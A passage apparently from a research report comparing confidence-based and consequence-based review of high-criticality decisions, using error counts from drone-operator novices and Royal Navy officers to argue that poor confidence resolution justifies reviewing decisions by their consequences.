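It would have worked equally badly, because resolution was near zero at every level. The novices got about 48 of every 100 highly critical decisions wrong. By the same calculation, reviewing the 30 they felt least sure about would have found about 15 errors, compared with about 14 for 30 chosen at random.

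The Royal Navy officers' results support the objection slightly more. Their correlation at high criticality was 0.18, which corresponds to finding about 16 errors instead of 13. But there were only 22 officers, and this approach would still have missed about 28 of their 44 errors.

The case for reviewing decisions according to their consequences requires only that people's confidence has poor resolution in dangerous decisions and that the errors that get through do serious harm. Poor resolution means that confidence does little to distinguish correct decisions from incorrect ones. Resolution in dangerous decisions was poor in both the drone and the naval experiments. Their results differ on whether it was any better in safe decisions, but the case for review does not depend on danger making confidence less informative.
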